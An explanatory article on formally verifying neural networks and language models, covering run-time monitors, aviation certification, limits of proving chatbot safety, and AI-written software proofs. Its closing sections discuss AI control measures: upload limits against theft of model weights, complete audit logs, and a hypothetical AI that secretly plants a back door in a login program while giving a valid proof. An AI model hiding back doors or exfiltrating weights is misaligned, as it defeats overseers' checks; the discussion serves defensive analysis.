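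Whether a property of the old network still holds for the new one depends on the margin. The old network also satisfied f ≥ 0, but the new one doesn't, since it outputs −0.03 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0.

A team can also plan for retraining by proving the property for a range of weights. Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, describe a 2023 method that bounds a network's output when its inputs and weights both vary within known limits. Such a proof covers every retrained version whose weights stay inside the limits. The limits have to be tight, however, because small changes in many weights add up. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 and each weight may move by 0.001, the sum entering the neuron can move by up to 1.

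If retraining changes only the last layers, any proved bounds on the earlier layers' outputs still hold, so only the last layers need new proofs. This is useful in transfer learning, where developers adapt a trained network to a new task and usually freeze its early layers.

Regulators give less credit for such similarities. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, all the main objectives for the learning process apply again after transfer learning. Even an unmodified network has to meet most of them again when it is used at another airport. When a network moves to a new processor, almost none of the learning objectives apply again, but the implementation objectives do. This is consistent with the possibility that rounding changes even though the weights stay the same.

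### Checking inputs while the system runs

A run-time monitor can detect when an input falls outside the region that the proofs cover. The simplest kind stores the verified boxes and compares each new input with them. If the input lies in a box, the system uses the network's output. Otherwise it switches to a fallback, such as an older controller or a human operator. With five inputs, checking one box takes at most ten comparisons, so a desktop computer could search 10,000 boxes in well under a millisecond.

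Almost no camera image would match a stored box, so a monitor could instead attempt a fresh local proof around each incoming image. Airbus's trial suggests that this is feasible for small networks, since CROWN took about 3.4 milliseconds per case when it processed cases in bulk. But the proof would show only that the answer is stable near that image, not that it is correct. The monitor could also check whether the right ReLUs are on and off, using an activation pattern as in the work of Geng and colleagues, but this too tests consistency rather than correctness.

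A monitor checks only the sensor reading. If a faulty sensor reports a gap of 60 metres when the true gap is 20, the reading may still lie well inside a verified box. The boxes should therefore allow for normal sensor error, and the system needs a separate way to detect faults, such as a second sensor.

The fallback also needs time to work. A driver who takes two seconds to react at 30 m/s travels 60 metres before responding. An alarm raised at the edge of the safe region comes too late, so the edge of the verified region has to lie well inside the safe region.

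A shield checks the network's proposed action instead of its input. Suppose that two cars can both brake at 6 m/s², and that the rear one is doing 30 m/s and the front one 20 m/s. If both brake fully at the same moment, the rear car needs a gap of

(30² − 20²) / (2·6) ≈ 42 metres

to avoid a collision. The shield lets the network choose the acceleration only while the gap will still be large enough after the next step, with an allowance for reaction time. Otherwise it brakes. The safety argument then rests on a few lines of ordinary code and the accuracy of the sensors, and it holds whatever the network does. For many controllers this is a better use of effort than a proof about the network.

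Newcomb and Ochoa found eight families of methods in 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025, two of which are run-time verification and shielding. They list limited real-world validation among the field's persistent gaps.

Operators can also use a monitor's records to detect changing conditions before anything goes wrong. For example, if the share of inputs outside the verified boxes rises from 1% to 5% over a year, the conditions have changed. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, recommends asking applicants how they will detect drifting data and falling performance after deployment.

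### What certification asks for in late 2026

A team can offer a formal proof to an aviation regulator as evidence, but no regulator appears to require one.

In its current guidance, Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI (March 2024), EASA asks applicants to show that a network is robust and to quantify how well it will perform on new data. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the agency's position as technology-neutral and list formal methods and run-time monitors among the techniques "being explored as acceptable means of compliance".

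EASA (2026) released the next version, Proposed Issue 03, in June and took comments until 12 August, but it is not yet final. The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. A separate proposal from November 2025, NPA 2025-07, would turn the approach into detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes NPA 2025-07 as the first of two stages.

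In aviation, even a proof would not be enough to get a network approved for the most critical functions. Software and hardware are graded by the harm a failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) downwards. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not at first accept any machine learning component at level A or B.

The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to give both regions one accepted process. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed it as under development, and no final version appears to have followed. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first release will cover only levels C and D. They describe a process standard that covers how to manage data, design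 and verify the model, and preserve its behaviour on the final hardware. A formal proof could serve as verification evidence, but they mention no requirement for one. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a report of supporting information for mid-2027, which might say more about methods.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has criticised the draft for concentrating on the development process rather than the finished network. It would prefer evidence about the network itself, such as how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, which a verifier can determine. For now, the FAA decides case by case. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on a way to approve a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. The evidence Bezzecchi and colleagues list for it is the design, the training data and process, and test results.

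Only ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, goes further. It deals specifically with formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and Fernandez Adiego reports that it recommends using them. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so this recommendation is not a condition for approval.

A team that submits a proof should expect questions about the verifier. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool might not need formal qualification if someone independently checks all its output. If a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Aviation already treats conventional development tools in much the same way. Few research verifiers could pass such a review, but a proof certificate with a small independent checker would help, because the team would then have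 to qualify the checker rather than the verifier.

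## Can a large language model be verified in this way?

Nobody appears to have proved a useful safety property of a language model as large as those people use in 2026. Part of the reason is that these models are enormous and combine their values in ways that verifiers handle badly. Even a perfect verifier would not be enough, because nobody can write down "harmful" or "dishonest" as an exact condition on text.

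### Size, attention and long inputs

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. From these it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those with the highest scores. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is small by today's standards, has 12 layers, 124 million parameters, 768 numbers per embedding and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-3, released a year later, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many.

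A network's size alone does not necessarily prevent verification, as the results for VGG-16 show. Attention is a harder obstacle because it compares tokens in pairs. For a text of 1,000 tokens, GPT-2 makes about 500,000 comparisons in each of its 144 attention heads, or 72 million in all. Each comparison sums 64 products, and both factors of every product depend on the text.

Researchers who verify language networks often track such values with zonotopes, which are more precise than plain intervals. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines a zonotope as the set of all points

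c + β₁·g₁ + … + β_q·g_q, with each β between −1 and 1.

Here c is the centre and each g is a direction in which the point can move. Two values that share a β move together, so the verifier keeps the dependence that intervals lose. Additions and multiplications by fixed weights are exact, but products of two varying values are not. Suppose that attention multiplies

a = 1 + 0.1·β₁ and b = 2 + 0.1·β₂.

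The result is

a·b = 2 + 0.2·β₁ + 0.1·β₂ + 0.01·β₁·β₂.

The last term doesn't fit the form of a zonotope, so the verifier replaces it with a new unknown, 0.01·β₃. The loss is negligible here. But if both ranges were ten times wider, the error term would be a hundred times larger, which is half the size of the centre value. Proofs about transformers therefore tend to work only for very small input regions.

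Memory is a problem too. A text of 100 tokens has 76,800 embedding values in GPT-2. If they can all vary independently, the zonotope needs 76,800 directions, each with 76,800 numbers. That is about 5.9 billion numbers, or 24 GB, before any product or softmax adds more directions. Doubling the text's length quadruples this total.

These figures are for choosing one token. A chatbot then adds that token to the text and runs again, so an answer of 500 tokens is a closed loop with 500 steps. If the bounds don't determine the next token at some step, the verifier would have to follow every possible continuation.

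Text has one advantage over temperatures and pixels, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. Ten tokens can form about 10^47 prompts, far too many to try. But if a product fills three blanks in a fixed prompt, with 100 permitted entries for each, a team can run all one million versions. If the software always picks the top-scoring token and computes the same way every time, these runs show whether the property holds as conclusively as a proof would.

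### Proofs about words and about GPT-2

*NLP Verification* (2024) divides earlier work on language networks into three groups, based on interval bounds, zonotopes and randomised smoothing. Much of this work concerns classifiers and word substitution. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five acceptable synonyms, the sentence has 6^10, or about 60 million, versions. The verifier can draw a box around the embeddings of the six options for each word and cover all these versions with one proof that the label stays the same throughout the boxes.

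A user could care whether a classifier's answer stays the same when words are replaced with listed substitutes. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* applies this property to gender bias, where swapping gendered words should not change the answer, and to the detection of toxic text. The guarantee covers only the listed substitutions, so it does not apply if someone rewrites the whole sentence.

Verification of models that generate text came later. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) certifies robustness for a single-layer model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers all 12 layers of GPT-2 and examines whether the model's next token stays the same when the embeddings of a text change by up to ε.

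The method builds a linear approximation from the slope of the output scores at the original text, then adds a remainder for the network's curvature. Each output score needs its own backward pass through the network. A small classifier with two classes needs two passes, while GPT-2 would need 50,257 for every text. This is impractical, so the full vocabulary needed special treatment.

At ε = 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 texts, using a safety factor of 2 in the remainder term. A factor of 1.5 had certified 54%, but some of the resulting bounds were wrong. With the larger factor, 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no wrong bounds. The larger factor has therefore been tested but not proved sufficient, and because the checks used only 150 different texts, they could well have missed a fault that affects 1% of texts.

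The property also has little relevance to what users type, because they choose words and can't move an embedding by 0.002. A box that small around one word's embedding will usually contain no other word. Boeing's object detector had the same problem, with a verified region smaller than the smallest change a camera could record. The achievement is completing the calculation for an entire GPT-2.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA, one of the VNN-COMP tools, to verify language models with zonotopes.

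### What a box of sentences contains

The safeNLP benchmark's queries concern only a small filter, not the transformer language model that gives it 30 numbers for each sentence. One of the filter's tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. In the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN decided nearly all of the queries.

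The difficulty is in interpreting the answers. Imagine that the language model produced two numbers instead of 30, and that it gave these values:

| Sentence | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Are you a robot? | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Am I talking to a machine? | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Is there a real person there? | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The smallest box around the three sentences runs from 0.20 to 0.30 in the first coordinate and from 0.50 to 0.90 in the second. A proof shows that the filter gives the same label to every point in this box, and so to any sentence that lands there. It doesn't show that those sentences all have the same meaning. If "I bought my son a robot" lands at (0.22, 0.60), the proof guarantees that the filter gives it the same label as the other three, which is the wrong label for it.

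New wordings may also land outside. Suppose that a box encloses ten rewordings, that an eleventh is just as typical, and that the 30 numbers vary independently. The eleventh falls outside the box on a given number only if it is the highest or lowest of the eleven, which has a probability of 2/11. The probability that it falls inside on all 30 is

(9/11)^30 ≈ 0.0024,

or about one in 400. With 100 rewordings it rises to about 55%. Real embeddings are not made of independent numbers, so more wordings may fall inside than this suggests, but a box drawn around a few examples is likely to miss many ways of asking the same question. A wider box would catch more of them, along with more sentences that mean something else.

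Counterexamples are also hard to test, because the verifier returns 30 numbers and there may be no sentence that produces them. An engineer can replay a counterexample from the cooling-tower controller as three temperatures, but can't type this one into the chatbot. The most practical check is to find real sentences that produce similar numbers and see how the filter labels them.

The proof also does not cover the language model that supplies the 30 numbers. If that model were the size of BERT, a text encoder with 110 million parameters, the verified filter would contain less than 0.004% of the system's parameters. Replacing the encoder would change the numbers for every sentence, so the old boxes would no longer enclose the rewordings they were built from.

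### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Another line of research tries to shorten proofs by first using mechanistic interpretability to work out how a network does its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers.

With four inputs, each taken from 64 possible numbers, there are about 16.8 million input sequences. Running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof can use the network's mechanism, in which attention gives the most weight to the largest number and the rest of the network copies that number to the output. The proof has to confirm both steps from the weights, but it can cover a few numbers at a time instead of every sequence. The result is a lower limit on accuracy, such as "correct for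 at least 95% of sequences".

The team tested 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter limits. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. These unexplained parts look like noise and mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they all push towards the wrong answer, and the errors compound.

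Later researchers made verification easier by building a small transformer from operations that a solver can express, replacing softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative. They could then verify the parts that close quotation marks and keep track of bracket types. A version the size of GPT-2 trained without trouble, but verifying it directly was still intractable.

A compact proof also requires a definition of the right answers. This is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers or the correct closing bracket, but no such definition exists for most questions people ask a chatbot.

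### Can anyone define "harmful"?

A safety property for a chatbot would look like this:

for all prompts p, H(model(p)) = "not harmful".

H has to be an exact function of the text. A list of forbidden phrases is exact, but it misses paraphrases and flags a history book that quotes the phrases. A trained classifier handles paraphrases better, but then the proof shows only that the model never writes anything this classifier flags.

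A developer who has such a classifier can get the same guarantee more simply by running it on every answer and withholding those it flags. A few lines of code then enforce the property whatever the model writes, just as one line can keep a fan's speed within its limits. So if H is easy to compute from a single answer, a proof about the model adds little safety, though it might reduce the number of answers withheld. A proof would be more useful for harms that a filter can't detect, but nobody can define those harms.

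Some harms depend on more than the text. A list of cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when mixed can help one reader avoid the gas and another make it. The words are the same in both cases, so no condition on the words can distinguish them. Other harms come from combining several answers that are each harmless alone.

Honesty is even harder to specify, because a false answer may be an honest mistake and a true one may be chosen to mislead. A definition of lying would have to compare the answer with what the model internally treats as true. Researchers can train detectors for this, but a proof that relies on such a detector inherits its errors, just as a proof about stop signs would inherit the errors of the network used to recognise them.

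One could instead define harm by what happens after the model acts. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann), the plan for a British research programme, gives the example of a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. This requires a mathematical model of the world in which the outcomes occur, but no definition of harmful text.

### The argument over provable safety

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed building AI safety on such models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach combines a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI's plans against both. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made the stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

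For example, an AI might propose a new schedule for a power grid together with a proof that, according to the world model, the chance of a blackout stays below one in a million. A "gatekeeper" program checks the proof and carries out the plan only if the proof is valid. Nobody has to verify the AI's weights, or even trust the AI, so its size doesn't matter. But the guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is.

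Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, objected in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. A proof about events in the world is therefore, at best, a proof about an approximation. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the same dispute, makes the same argument about biology and describes the missing knowledge as "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

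Omohundro replied that the known laws of physics already cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules. This is a good answer for bridges and computer chips but a poor one for a new virus, because nobody can calculate a virus's effects on a person from the laws of particle physics. Engineers also rely on approximations that suit one purpose and depend on measured constants.

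His better reply is that people can design systems whose safety is easy to prove, with an AI's help, rather than verify arbitrary ones. That answers the complaint that existing software and machines are too messy, but it doesn't help with effects on things outside the design. For example, an AI agent could send only permitted queries to a database elsewhere on the internet, and one unusual sequence of them could trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would need an exact description of every machine that the agent might affect.

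As a partial remedy, Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model, and a backup controller that takes over when needed. A power grid can often survive a few minutes on a backup controller. A monitor helps much less when the first departure from the model is already the disaster, as with the release of a dangerous organism.

A further objection comes from logic. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a proof that extends Gödel's incompleteness reasoning to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Such a result bears mainly on whether a general-purpose AI can be made permanently secure. It doesn't rule out proving one stated property of one fixed network, which verifiers do routinely.

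The critics have the stronger case on chatbots, because a chatbot's effects depend on what people believe and do after reading its answers, and nobody has a world model that covers this. The defenders' case is more convincing where engineers already rely on a mathematical model in decisions that put lives at risk.

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded the most ambitious attempt to apply these ideas. The original plan, from early 2024, was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers a timely international consensus less likely and aims for society's resilience instead. AI had also advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools that existing AI can use to write and check proofs.

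Neither change is an admission that world models are impossible, and the plan still lists power grids, epidemics and the climate as possible applications. But the programme has started with cybersecurity, where the relevant world is mostly software, which people can describe exactly.

### Proving the software instead

AI is now very good at proving things about ordinary code. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the formal-methods firm Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Gross and Agrawal, who worked on the compact proofs, co-wrote the report.

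The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to programs and watches for crashes. Each fuzz test contains a small program that passes arbitrary data to a library. As OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains, the researchers converted these tests automatically into formal specifications. The property has the same form as one for a neural network:

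for all inputs x under 64 MB, the program exits normally.

That excludes crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof-checking program. They total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). According to OpenNET, a typical program has about 18,000 machine instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. People don't have to review all this by hand, which would be impossible, because Rocq checks every step.

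During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. It also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format.

It is easier to prove things about code than about weights because programmers write code in pieces that each have a purpose, and an individual weight has no such purpose. A proof can establish that a certain check keeps an index inside its buffer, then use that fact everywhere else. The property also did not have to be invented, since the people who wrote the fuzz tests had already decided what counts as a failure.

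EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers only 239 entry points into the libraries and assumes a modelled Linux system on a RISC-V processor. Most phones and servers have ARM or x86 processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions. People who use these devices benefit from the bug fixes, but the proofs don't cover the programs they run.

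### When an AI writes the specification too

Other projects leave even the choice of properties to AI. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that study a program, write specifications for it and prove them, with almost no human work. On three real programs, the agents produced over 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

We can't tell from the number of theorems how many of them matter. A program can be proved to meet a wrong specification and still do the wrong thing. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a published benchmark that judges AI on writing programs together with proofs. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, even though people had written those specifications and the tasks were far easier to define than honesty.

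In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Claude translated part of Anthropic's own software into the language of a proof checker and found enough bugs for 16 sets of corrections. The bugs were real, but a proof about the translation applies to the software only if the translation is faithful. They conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work will be in the specifications, models and assumptions. Ammann draws the same conclusion and funds research on helping people to audit them.

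### A proof about code is not a proof about the weights

Several projects apply these methods to the software around language models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project that is building software to run language models for many customers at once. Its proofs should rule out faults that stop the service or let one customer's data reach another through a shared GPU. The project uses AI to write the proofs because, according to ARIA, AI can speed up the work without having to be trusted.

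*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests proving a limit on how much data an AI agent can send out of a network. At a limit of 1 GB a day, stealing 1,000 GB of model weights over that connection would take nearly three years, unless they were compressed first. The agenda also proposes audit logs that are provably complete. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes data centres that combine formally verified protocols with data diodes, devices that let data through in one direction only. RAND's researchers think such data centres are feasible today, although the restrictions on connections and software would make them unsuitable for most uses.

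None of these proofs says anything about how the model will behave.

| What is proved | What it prevents | What the model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The server keeps customers' data apart | Leaks from one customer to another through the server | Give any customer a harmful answer |
| Uploads stay below a daily limit | Quick theft of the weights over the network | Send a short, harmful message |
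| The audit log is complete | Hiding an action from the log | Take the action |
| A file reader never crashes | Attacks that crash the reader with a malformed file | Misreport what the file contains |

The same applies to code that a model writes. Suppose an AI writes a login program with a proof that it never crashes, but secretly makes it accept a second password. The proof is still valid, because a program can have a back door without crashing. Requiring a proof that the program accepts only the owner's password would expose the back door, but someone has to think of requiring it. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to develop verified software, but says it is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety".

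Proofs about the surrounding code do have one advantage over proofs about a network, which is that they can hold for any weights at all. Suppose that a bank lets a language model make payments, and that every payment passes through a short program with a daily limit of £500. The bank can prove that

for all sequences of model outputs, the payments in one day total at most £500.

The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it still holds if the model is retrained or even replaced, but it doesn't rule out the model sending the £500 to a fraudster.
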